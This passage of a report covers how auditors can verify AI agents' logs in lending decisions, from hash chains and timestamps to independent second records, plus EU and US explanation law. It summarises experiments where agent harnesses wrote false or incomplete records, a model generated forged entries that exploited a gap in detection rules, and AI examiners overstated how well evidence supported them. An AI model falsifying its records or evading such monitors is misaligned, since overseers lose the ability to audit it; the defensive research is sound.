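The lender owes the applicant an answer, but other companies may have the evidence for it, and the lender's own records may be incomplete. Piernot reports in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies that connect an outside model to their own software often log the inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, thresholds or later processing that shaped the result.

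Suppose the applicant complains in October about an application declined in March. The lender has the request and the response, but the model company has replaced the model twice since March under the same product name. The fraud-check company keeps a separate log with its own reference numbers. Each company may have kept its records in good faith, but nobody can combine them to reconstruct the decision.

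A shared identifier solves part of this problem. In the credit service that Guda and colleagues describe, the tools already produced logs that were good enough for debugging, but the entries did not include the applicant's case number. The team then required every tool call to carry the case number and stored it with every response. After that, internal auditors could start from one number and recover the full chain of tool calls behind a decision. The change took a lot of work because the team had to alter and retest every tool. This account comes from the people who built the service, and the audit records behind it are confidential, but it is believable that including a case number takes much less work before the tools are built.

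The method can also produce a log that looks complete but is not. This can happen when a script calls a tool directly and bypasses the layer that adds the case number. Guda and colleagues regard this as the main way their guarantee fails in practice.

Between companies, a request number is not enough, because they may disagree about what one asked the other to do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "broken attribution chain" for records that nobody can join across an organisational boundary. It proposes that each organisation keep its own segment of the log, use a shared identity system and sign its entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) considers two organisations that dispute whether an agent's action was authorised. The record then has to establish who asked whom, in a form that a neutral third party can verify without trusting either side. If the lender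 says it requested only an identity check and the fraud-check company says it received a request for a full search, both logs should contain the same request, with the same number and stated limits.

Identifiers let people join records that still exist, but they do not oblige anyone to keep those records or hand them over. The lender would need contract terms for that. A reasonable set would require the model company and the other suppliers to:

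- return the exact version of their model or software with every response;
- store the lender's case number in their own logs;
- keep those logs for as long as the lender keeps its own;
- give notice before they change or replace a model;
- produce the entries for a named case within a fixed time.

A small lender may lack the bargaining power to get these terms from a large model company. That is a reason to put the terms in the monitoring condition itself, so that the model company has to offer them to every customer.

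Responsibility for logging also needs to be divided among the companies involved. The agent's developer should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. The developer should also let users inspect what the agent did on their behalf. The deployer should fit the logging to its own use, protect the logs against alteration, and set up alerts so that it can respond to incidents. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep their audit trails consistent across companies. When the agents belong to different firms, no company is the obvious one to do this. Nian and colleagues list this as an open problem, including how several parties, each with part of the record, could reach a joint verdict without one of them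 holding all of it.

### How close are existing agents?

Nian and colleagues support their framework with three sets of measurements, all made with tools that members of their group developed. They have not yet fully audited any deployed system, and they examined only open-source software, so the results provide little evidence about commercial services.

*Agent Audit* (Zhang and Nian, 2026) describes a scanner that examines code without running it. The scanner produced 617 security findings in six well-known agent projects, 269 of them critical. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model, which could let an attacker run commands or extract data. In a separate test, the scanner found 40 of 42 known vulnerabilities and raised 6 false alarms.

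The total of 617 findings is weaker evidence than it first appears, partly because only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When the group ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, it produced 680 findings, and automatic sorting classed 615 of those as likely false positives. The findings are also security weaknesses, which are at best indirect evidence about logs, because an agent's security doesn't determine how much it records. A direct count of missing approval fields or model versions would have been more informative.

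The measurements of delay, which come from a program called Aegis, are more convincing. Aegis allows each tool call, blocks it or refers it to a person, and records the tool's name, the arguments, the output, the time and the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so a user would not notice. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the researchers prepared and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its records identify the component that made each call but only part of the chain of delegation behind it. The lender could therefore log what its agent did with very little delay, but would have to do extra work to show on whose behalf a second agent acted.

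Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, tested what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. They gave each agent in a group a secret key that slightly biased its choice of words. An auditor with the keys and only the final text could then estimate which agent had written each passage. In groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the text correctly.

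The researchers also removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed runs and tried to identify which agent had caused each failure. They succeeded in about 22% to 24% of cases with the hidden signals, compared with at most 4% without them. With the names intact, the success rate was between 33% and 54%, so the signals restored roughly half of the accuracy lost by removing the names. The method works only if every agent carries the signal from the start and every agent's operator cooperates, and heavy rewriting of the text weakens it. It also recovers only authorship. For the declined loan, it might show which agent wrote the sentence about the missed payment, but not whether the bureau's file arrived or whether a loan officer approved the decision.

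## How can an outsider tell whether a log is true and complete?

A lender could fill in every field an auditor needs and still hand over a false log. Before relying on the log, an outsider has to establish that nobody has changed the entries since the harness wrote them, that each entry was true when written, and that no event is missing. Standard cryptographic tools can show that the entries are unchanged, but the outsider needs a record written by someone other than the lender to check that the log is true and complete.

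### Unchanged, true and complete

One entry in the loan log reads "10:02:14, credit bureau returned a file". If the harness originally recorded a time-out and an employee later replaced it with this entry, the log has been altered. If the query timed out but the harness recorded a file anyway, the entry was false from the start, though nobody altered it. If the agent also looked up the applicant's sister and the harness didn't record that, the log is incomplete, even though every entry in it may be true and unaltered.

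"True" here means that the event happened as recorded. An entry that accurately copies the bureau's file is true in this sense even if the bureau has confused two customers.

Financial auditors already treat truth and completeness as separate questions. As Zhao notes, an international auditing standard distinguishes "occurrence" (the recorded events happened) from "completeness" (the records include every event). In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) found that most AI agents keep simple, weakly protected log files. The researchers successfully tampered with the logs of three of the four agents they tested.

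### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash function takes data of any length and computes a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash, so a hash can be used to identify the data it was computed from.

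In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. If e_i is entry number i, then

h_i = H(h_(i-1), e_i)

where H is the hash function and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Suppose the loan log has three entries:

- e_1: the agent queries the credit bureau
- e_2: the query times out
- e_3: the agent declines the application

The harness computes h_1 = H(h_0, e_1), h_2 = H(h_1, e_2) and h_3 = H(h_2, e_3), and stores each hash beside its entry. Later, someone at the lender changes e_2 to "the bureau returns a file". An auditor then recomputes the chain from the beginning. The hashes in this table are invented and shortened to four characters.

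| Entry | Stored hash | Hash the auditor computes |
|---|---|---|
| e_1: the agent queries the bureau | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| e_2: the bureau returns a file (edited) | b40d | 19f2 |
| e_3: the agent declines the application | e583 | 6aa7 |

The mismatch begins at entry two, so the auditor knows where the edit is. h_3 also fails to match, although e_3 is unchanged, because h_3 depends on h_2. Deleting e_2 or swapping it with e_3 would also cause a mismatch.

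Anyone who can edit the entries can usually recompute the hashes too. If the lender replaces b40d and e583 with 19f2 and 6aa7, the altered log passes every check. An auditor can detect this only with a copy of the original h_3, kept somewhere the lender cannot reach. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design that checks agents' permissions on a separate machine, has the same weakness. A person with enough access could rewrite its whole chain, and only a hash stored elsewhere would reveal the change. Deleting the final entry of a chain also leaves a shorter chain that is still valid.

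### Signatures, timestamps and Merkle trees

A digital signature links a log to the holder of a private key. The lender signs h_3 with its private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Because h_3 depends on every earlier entry, one signature covers the whole log. The signature prevents an intruder without the private key from substituting another log, and makes it hard for the lender to deny having issued this one. But the lender can still rewrite the log and sign it again.

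An outside timestamp can reveal later changes to the log. The lender sends the final hash, h_3, to a timestamping authority, which adds the date and time, signs the result and sends it back. The authority receives only the 32-byte hash, so it learns nothing about the applicants. If the lender rewrites its March log in June, the final hash changes, and an honest authority will not give the new hash a March date.

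Entries added since the last timestamp are still exposed to tampering, so the lender has to deposit hashes often. *Agent Flight Recorder* calculates that if a service logs one event a second and deposits a hash every hundred events, the window of exposure is 100 seconds. Publishing those hashes on a low-cost public blockchain would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events. According to the paper, a blockchain is justified mainly when the parties have not already agreed on an intermediary they all trust. A lender and its regulator could agree on a timestamping authority instead.

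To connect one entry in a hash chain to the final hash, the lender has to supply everything that came after it, which is awkward when the log is very large. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. Eight entries produce eight hashes, then four, then two, then the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the lender supplies the entry and three hashes: one for entry 4, one covering entries 1 and 2, and one covering entries 5 to 8. The auditor combines them step by step and checks that the result equals a root the timestamping authority has already dated.

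Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to this proof. A log with n entries needs about log₂ n hashes, and

log₂(1,000,000,000) ≈ 29.9

so thirty hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte, can prove that one entry belongs to a log of a billion. An applicant could confirm that the lender's log includes their application without seeing anyone else's.

*Agent Flight Recorder* reports a test of these layers on an artificial log of 10,000 events, with tampering at ten positions. The hash chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the tenth, the last event in the log. With Merkle trees added, the system caught them at all ten. An operator could still show two auditors different histories, each valid on its own, and only the published roots exposed this. The full system took about 48 microseconds per event.

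### A valid chain over a false record

None of these tools tests whether an entry is true. A false entry still gets a valid hash, and an event that the harness never recorded has no hash to check. *Agent Flight Recorder* states that completeness is not one of its goals, and acknowledges that nobody can trust entries written after an attacker has taken over the machine.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested whether a hash chain exposes records that were false when written. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's own account of its conduct does not prove it. The researchers added a hash chain to the log of aider, an open-source coding agent, and made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left a reply from the model out of the log, and in another 14 it added a statement that the model had never made. The hash chain passed verification in all 28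 runs.

The same limit applies to commercial services that use this kind of log. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source, hash-chained audit trail that a vendor runs but cannot edit, and that the customer can verify. By checking the chain, the customer can confirm that the vendor has not changed the log, but not that the vendor's software recorded everything.

Dai and colleagues also examined the code of sixteen agent frameworks, the software that people use to build and run agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept a log that the software only added to, and one of these computed a checksum over its log. The other thirteen had no such log. The researchers used a language model to examine the code and required it to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model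 from a second vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no framework that passed. The sample excludes tools without public source code, such as Claude Code, so closed commercial products might do better.

A record can also mislead when nobody has been dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several at once, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but it records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of the saved records lacked tool calls that the model had made, for this reason or a similar one. Each record looked complete, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had kept a separate record. They checked 365 unaltered records and found that 33 would have misled a reader. Nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

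### Can a careful reader spot a false record?

Dai and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether an experienced reader can notice what a hash chain cannot show. Five harnesses each attempted fourteen programming tasks twice, with a limit of seven minutes per attempt. Three of the harnesses (aider, cline and opencode) are products, and two (SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) are research tools. Eight tasks recreated faults from real production incidents with synthetic data, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs. These 140 "primary" runs used Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers then did another 140 runs with DeepSeek V4, and 84 with GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses.

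Three AI models acted as examiners. Each read the record of one run, plus the output of the failing test before the run and the final code changes, neither of which the harness had written. The examiner had to state what the agent did, what the fault was, whether the agent fixed it, and whether anyone had altered the record. It also had to quote its evidence, and a program then identified who had written each quoted passage. Panels of volunteers answered some of the same questions.

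To test whether examiners could recognise alterations, the researchers copied 115 records and made one change to each copy by removing something, rewriting something, or adding something that had never happened. They refined their method until Sonnet 5 could pick the altered copy from a side-by-side pair only 57.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

| Reader | Named the fault | Called altered records altered | Called unaltered records altered |
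|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority vote | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

The records were useful for finding faults, since the models named the fault in at most 17% of runs when they had only the final code. The models were much worse at noticing alterations. Gemini caught 85% of the altered logs but also raised many false alarms. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 logs, ten of them altered. At these rates, Gemini would flag eight or nine of the ten, along with more than 400 unaltered logs. Sonnet would flag about five of the ten and about 50 unaltered logs, so neither model's flags would justify accusing anyone.

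The models also overstated how much of their evidence was corroborated. The researchers counted a quoted passage as corroborated if it was anything other than the agent's own words, so even tool output that the harness had filed would count. By this generous standard, 69% of Sonnet's evidence was corroborated, 41% of Gemini's and 48% of DeepSeek's, while the models' own figures were 87%, 96% and 94%. A regulator that uses an AI system to read logs should therefore not rely on the system's own assessment of how well the log supports its findings.

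Omissions were especially hard to notice. When asked directly whether a record was faithful, Sonnet rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 honest ones. Invented statements were easier to notice. Sonnet flagged all 14 when asked directly, but when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented statement as the agent's own report every time.

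### A second record, kept outside the harness

Dai and colleagues propose a second record of the same events, kept by a party outside the harness. Any harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so the researchers placed recorders at those two points. One logged every request to the model and every reply. The other logged every program that started and every file that changed. The second record was itself hash-chained and timestamped.

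A program then compared the two records. It classed anything found only in the second record as an omission, and anything found only in the harness's record as an invention or a rewrite. This comparison requires no judgement about what looks suspicious. In the primary runs, giving the second record to the AI examiners barely changed how often they named the fault, but the researchers did not ask them to use it to look for alterations.

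The comparison caught all 28 false records that had passed the hash-chain check. The most convincing test used the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, because the researchers had fixed every rule before those runs began. In that test, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. It reported missing tool calls in 15 of the unaltered records, but SWE-agent had in fact omitted those calls.

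On records from the DeepSeek runs, which covered all five harnesses, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations. It also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records when it used only the exceptions that the researchers had listed beforehand. That number fell to one after they added exceptions for text that harnesses have good reason to write or keep on their own. The false-alarm rate is harder to interpret because they added these exceptions afterwards. The GPT-5.5 test largely removes this doubt, since nobody could adjust the rules to fit the results. When the researchers later ran the other two harnesses under the same fixed rules, the comparison caught 52 of 56 alterations and again raised no false alarms.

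The researchers also gave a model the rules and asked it to invent entries that would pass. All 65 attempts that used new text failed, but 35 others exploited a gap in the original rules. A one-line repair after the first round closed the gap, and none of the 50 attempts in the second round passed the repaired rules.

In a harder case, the harness gave the model a false test result and put the same result in its own record. The log of model traffic then contained the false result too. The log of programs contained the real result, which revealed the false one in all 11 runs where this happened.

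The second record adds little overhead. It needs about 1.08 times the storage of the record it checks, although the way the researchers stored it took 2.78 times. Sending model traffic through the recorder added about a millisecond per call.

These results are strong, but they cover only short coding tasks and one honest operator. Coding is also unusually easy to check from outside because a computer records whether each test passes or fails, and loan decisions have no equivalent test. If a lender's harness gave the model a false bureau file and logged that same file, the log would match the copy captured by a recorder between the harness and the model. An outsider could detect the false file only by checking it against the bureau's own record.

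*DFAH-Bench* (2026) tested agents that checked whether artificial accounting figures agreed. The researchers deleted tool calls from the records and compared them with a second record made as each tool finished. When they deleted every call, a simple check for required calls missed 24 of the 48 cases because the tools in those cases were optional. Comparing two records avoids this problem because it doesn't require knowing in advance which calls should appear. But the same running program produced both records, so the experiment provides little evidence about programs that falsify their records.

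### Who could write the second record?

Dai and colleagues ran the sandbox themselves and had no reason to falsify their second record, but a regulator cannot assume that the company it is auditing has no such reason.

In the loan example, the lender runs the harness and another company runs the model, so the model company could keep a second record of everything that passes between them. The researchers also tested this option by retrieving the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 test. Every copy matched their own record exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of just under three-quarters of the calls, so an auditor could not count on a full set.

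This option is unavailable if the lender buys a finished agent from a company that runs the model, the harness and the storage. That company would write every internal record, so agreement among them would prove very little, and the second writer would have to be someone outside the company. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about logs that software can only add to. They can provide evidence of tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the operator if it also controls the log.

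| Possible second writer | What it could record | What it would miss | Why it might not be independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, such as the lender | Its own requests and the answers it receives | The agent's steps in between | It may be a party to the dispute |
| Cloud host | Programs, files and network connections on its machines | The content of encrypted traffic, and actions elsewhere | It may belong to the AI company |
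| Called service, such as the credit bureau | Every request that reaches it and every reply it sends | Actions that do not involve it | It may collude with the operator |
| Regulator's recorder | Whatever the company has to send through it | Traffic that goes around it | The company may control its installation |

The cheapest option is for the customer to check the log. The lender could keep its own requests and the answers it received, and collect the latest hash of the agent company's log every day. It could then detect changes to old entries using the hashes, and find missing requests by comparing its records with the log. It still could not detect tool calls that the agent company had left out. And if an applicant sued the lender, the lender's copy would also come from an interested party.

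A cloud host can observe the harness from outside, much as the researchers' recorder did when it logged programs and files. But *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that users of Amazon's CloudTrail, which protects cloud logs with linked hashes, have to trust Amazon, and that is no help if Amazon is a party to the dispute. An AI company that runs its agents in its own data centres creates the same problem.

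When an agent acts on the outside world, the service it calls is probably the best second party to record what it did. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a system called Sello, in which the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt with its own key, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. The receipt contains the outcome, the time, and hashes of the request and the reply. The credit bureau could issue a receipt for each query and the email service could issue one for each message. The agent company could not forge these receipts.

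How much an outsider can trust a receipt depends heavily on who signs it. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system in which the agent's own runtime produces the receipts. These receipts can reveal when a model reports five search results but the tool returned three. However, a dishonest runtime could falsify the receipts as easily as the log.

Figuera acknowledges that an action involving no participating service leaves no receipt, that a service might collude with the operator, and that a valid receipt does not show that the set is complete. The most immediate obstacle is that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. A monitoring condition could give them one, for instance by allowing lenders to use agents only with bureaus that issue receipts. Until then, an auditor could compare the agent's log with the bureau's ordinary access log, which would be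 less convenient but could reveal many of the same gaps.

Zhao applies such a comparison to the earlier example of a firm that claims a person approved every email with an attachment that its agent sent outside the firm in March. The auditor has logs from the agent, the server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway that every outgoing email must pass through. All three logs agree on one email. For another, the gateway recorded a delivery, but the permission server has no approval, and the agent's log contains only a confirmation from its own chat window. If the permission server's log is complete, that email disproves the firm's claim.

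Proving the claim takes far more evidence, because the gateway must have captured every email and each one must match an approval. The permission and gateway logs are independent of the agent but not of the firm, since the firm's own staff supply them. This weakens the example as a model for regulators.

A regulator could instead require an approved recorder at the points where the harness contacts the model and outside tools. This would be the most independent option and the most intrusive, since the recorder would hold a copy of whatever users typed. All traffic to the model and tools would also have to pass through it. Dai and colleagues enforced this in the GPT-5.5 test by letting each run reach the network only through their recorder, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. A company that owns the machines could remove that isolation. *Agent Flight Recorder* suggests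 using protected hardware to produce signed evidence that the recording software is an unmodified, published version. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, though flaws in the hardware or a stolen key could still defeat it.

Not every service needs this much protection. Dai and colleagues rank records from weakest to strongest: no lasting record, a log that one writer can only add to, a second writer's record, a second writer's record with an outside timestamp, and a ledger shared by several parties. None of the sixteen frameworks reached the level of a second writer's record. A regulator could reasonably require a timestamped second record for declined loans, where the bureau and the email service already keep records, but accept a timestamped log from a chatbot that only explains interest rates.

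## What can the law require an explanation to say?

A lender with a complete and corroborated log can prove that its agent declined an application, but it still has to tell the applicant why. Laws and contracts often set this duty by requiring the system to be "explainable", which is too vague to test. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, found no agreed definition of the word. US regulators define explainability as how a system uses inputs to produce outputs, while the OECD's definition depends on whether the people affected can understand how the system reached its result. A lender could meet one definition and fail the other. Explainability is also a matter of degree, so a supervisor may only be able to conclude that a model is explainable "to a certain extent".

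The requirement becomes testable once whoever writes it has settled four things:

- who receives the explanation;
- whether it covers one decision, the model's general behaviour or the organisation's whole process;
- what the recipient must be able to do with it;
- how accurate it must be, and how an auditor will measure that.

Existing laws usually name the recipient, but they rarely set a measure of accuracy.

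### One decline, three explanations

Suppose the lender has investigated the decline from the earlier example. Repayments on existing debts take up 46% of the applicant's income, and the credit policy sets a limit of 40%. The missed payment turned out not to matter, because the agent still declined the application when testers removed it from the file. With these invented figures, the lender could write to the applicant:

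> We declined your application because repayments on your existing debts take up 46% of your income. If they had taken up 40% or less, we would have approved it. Your missed payment did not change the result. The debt figures came from the credit bureau named below. You can ask for a copy of your data, correct any mistakes, and ask a loan officer to reconsider.

The loan officer who handles that request needs to know where the agent might have gone wrong:

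> The agent declined case 2217 under version 12 of the credit policy. It used a bureau file dated 3 March and an unverified income figure. It had no information about savings. In ten repeat runs it declined nine times. The income is worth checking first, because an income 15% higher would bring repayments down to the limit.

The regulator wants to know how the agent treats applicants in general:

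> In March the agent decided 12,400 applications and declined 5,100, and loan officers later reversed 140 of those declines. We changed only the postcode in 2,000 past applications, and the decision changed in nine. The attached file gives the test method, the model version and the nine cases.

None of these could replace the others. Every letter to an applicant could be true even if the agent applied a lower debt limit in some districts, and the regulator's statistics would not help an applicant find a mistake in a bureau file. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call an explanation of one output "local" and an explanation of a model's overall behaviour "global". They expect customers to care mainly about local explanations, and developers and regulators about global ones.

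### What an applicant can demand under EU data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. A company may automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

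Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disputed for years whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision, because only the preamble mentions one, and a preamble is not binding on its own. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), ruling that the person affected is entitled to such an explanation.

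The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The credit company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The company told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed indicated very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this information was inadequate, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK sued again.

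The second Austrian court appointed an expert, who said the company should disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let her check this, the company would also have to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice instead held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because an ordinary person could not use either. The company must tell CK which of her data it used, in terms she can understand, however complex its system is. For a credit profile, a national court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. The second sentence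 of our lender's letter to the applicant is such a statement.

The ruling settles three of the four choices fairly well. The person affected receives the explanation, it covers the decision about that person, and it must be good enough for the person to contest the decision. The ruling is weaker on accuracy. The phrase "actually applied" rules out a false account, and the court required Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the disclosed score differed from the real one. But the Austrian court also asked whether the information must let the person verify that the decision followed the stated logic, and the Court of Justice did not include such a power in its answer. If a company objects that full disclosure would reveal trade secrets, an authority or court examines the material and decides what to release.

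A statement about how different data would have changed the decision can also be true but selective. Our applicant would have qualified with lower debts or a higher income, and the lender chooses which to mention.

Article 22 covers only decisions without meaningful human involvement. The Court of Justice closed one loophole in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, which held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The article would still not cover a decision by a loan officer who weighs the agent's recommendation against other evidence.

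### What the AI Act adds

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make its operation transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover matters such as the system's accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, ability to provide information that helps explain an output. The provider writes these instructions before anyone applies for a loan, so they can describe only the system's general behaviour. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for credit systems, but it does little for our lender, which is probably both provider and deployer and would be writing instructions for its own staff.

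*Article 86* lets a person affected by a deployer's decision demand clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The deployer must have based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and most of that list is covered, including credit systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so its main use will be in cases that Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover, such as when a loan officer makes the final decision on the agent's advice.

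The wording may permit an explanation with little detail. For example, "The agent recommended a decline because of your debts, and a loan officer agreed" describes the agent's role and arguably the main elements of the decision. It doesn't show what made the agent recommend a decline, and courts have not yet decided whether an explanation must do so.

The starting date of Article 86 is also unclear. The Digital Omnibus left the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 unchanged, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, and Article 86 is outside the chapter whose duties the Omnibus postponed. The right therefore formally exists already, but it covers only high-risk systems, and credit systems will not count as high-risk until December 2027. The better reading is probably that nobody can use the right before then, so an applicant in the EU should rely on the GDPR in the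 meantime.

### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law requires less explanation but defines it more precisely. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes two purposes for this duty, which are to make lenders less likely to discriminate and to show applicants where they fall short.

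Under the official interpretation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. The lender may not omit a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is obscure, but giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, points out that a lender cannot simply cite its internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score. But the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, so our lender could comply by writing "existing debts" without mentioning the 40% limit.

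The interpretation also describes ways of finding the principal reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who reached the pass mark or slightly exceeded it. Suppose our lender used a simple scorecard with a pass mark of 450:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
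| Existing debts | 60 | 140 | 80 |
| Payment history | 135 | 150 | 15 |
| Time at address | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Income | 115 | 110 | 0 |
| Total | 370 | 460 | |

Debts are the main reason, so an email that mentioned only the missed payment, like the one in the original example, would break the rule.

An agent built on a language model awards no points, so there are no shortfalls to compare. If a lender uses judgement instead of a scoring system, the reasons must relate to what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed, but no person makes the decision in an automated decline. The lender still has a general duty to describe the real factors accurately, but the interpretation contains no method for finding them in a language model.

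In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that they owe specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms, and a 2023 circular warned them against choosing an approximate reason from a sample form. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The regulation and its official interpretation remain in force, so a lender that cannot identify its agent's reasons is still not exempt.

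Bank regulators have removed older guidance too. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), announced new guidance that the OCC issued in April with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It rescinded the agencies' main guidance on model risk, from 2011, and a 1997 OCC bulletin on credit scoring models. The new guidance is not enforceable, and it excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of both. In November, PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that the OCC was giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

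States can require more. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and let them correct it, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). On 2 December, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that the state had adopted the law's implementing rules, which expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection.

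### Letting the bank set the standard

Financial supervisors usually treat explainability as part of managing model risk, which includes the losses a bank may suffer from relying on a flawed model. In Canada, *Guideline E-23* from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) will apply to federally regulated banks and insurers from 1 May 2027. Unlike the US guidance, it expressly covers autonomous AI models.

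When an institution first justifies using a model under E-23, it decides how explainable the model needs to be. The level can depend on the model's purpose and autonomy, the law, and the possible effect on customers. Reviewers independent of the developers then check whether the outputs are "appropriately explainable" for that use. Before the model goes live, the institution reviews the requirement again and arranges for explanations to reach the right people. It may approve a model with known weaknesses if other controls compensate for them.

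This lets an auditor check whether the bank met its own written standard, but the bank could write an easy one. When institutions asked for more guidance on explainability, OSFI added it at each stage of a model's life but did not set a minimum level.

Other supervisors are stricter about bought models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the central bank of the United Arab Emirates treats a third-party model as unfit for purpose if the firm using it does not fully understand it. Few lenders could honestly say they fully understand a large language model, so applying this rule strictly would keep our lender's agent out of the market.

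### Should a lender use only models that people can read?

Some researchers would avoid the problem by requiring simple models for high-stakes decisions. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in 2019. Rudin argued that a separate explanation simpler than the model must be wrong for some applicants, because if it matched the model for every applicant, the lender could use the explanation and discard the model. Rudin also disputed that simple models are usually less accurate on well-organised data such as credit files. In one example, a short list of rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, the court software that ProPublica investigated.

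With a scorecard, the lender can calculate the reason for a decline exactly, and an auditor can repeat the calculation. No test of a language model offers the same certainty. But even a simple type of model can be hard to read. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once, so most readers might be unable to follow a decision tree with hundreds of branches. A scorecard also can't process a letter from an employer. If it predicts repayment less well, the lender will make wrong decisions about some applicants, even though it can explain those decisions clearly.

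Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would exempt a complex model from explainability standards only if it performs unambiguously and significantly better than simpler ones, the gap in explainability is limited, and the lender adds safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and a mechanism that stops the model in extreme conditions. They also suggest making developers justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones under varied conditions. Much of the dispute would then become a question of fact, since the lender could run a scorecard and its agent on the same past applications and measure the difference.

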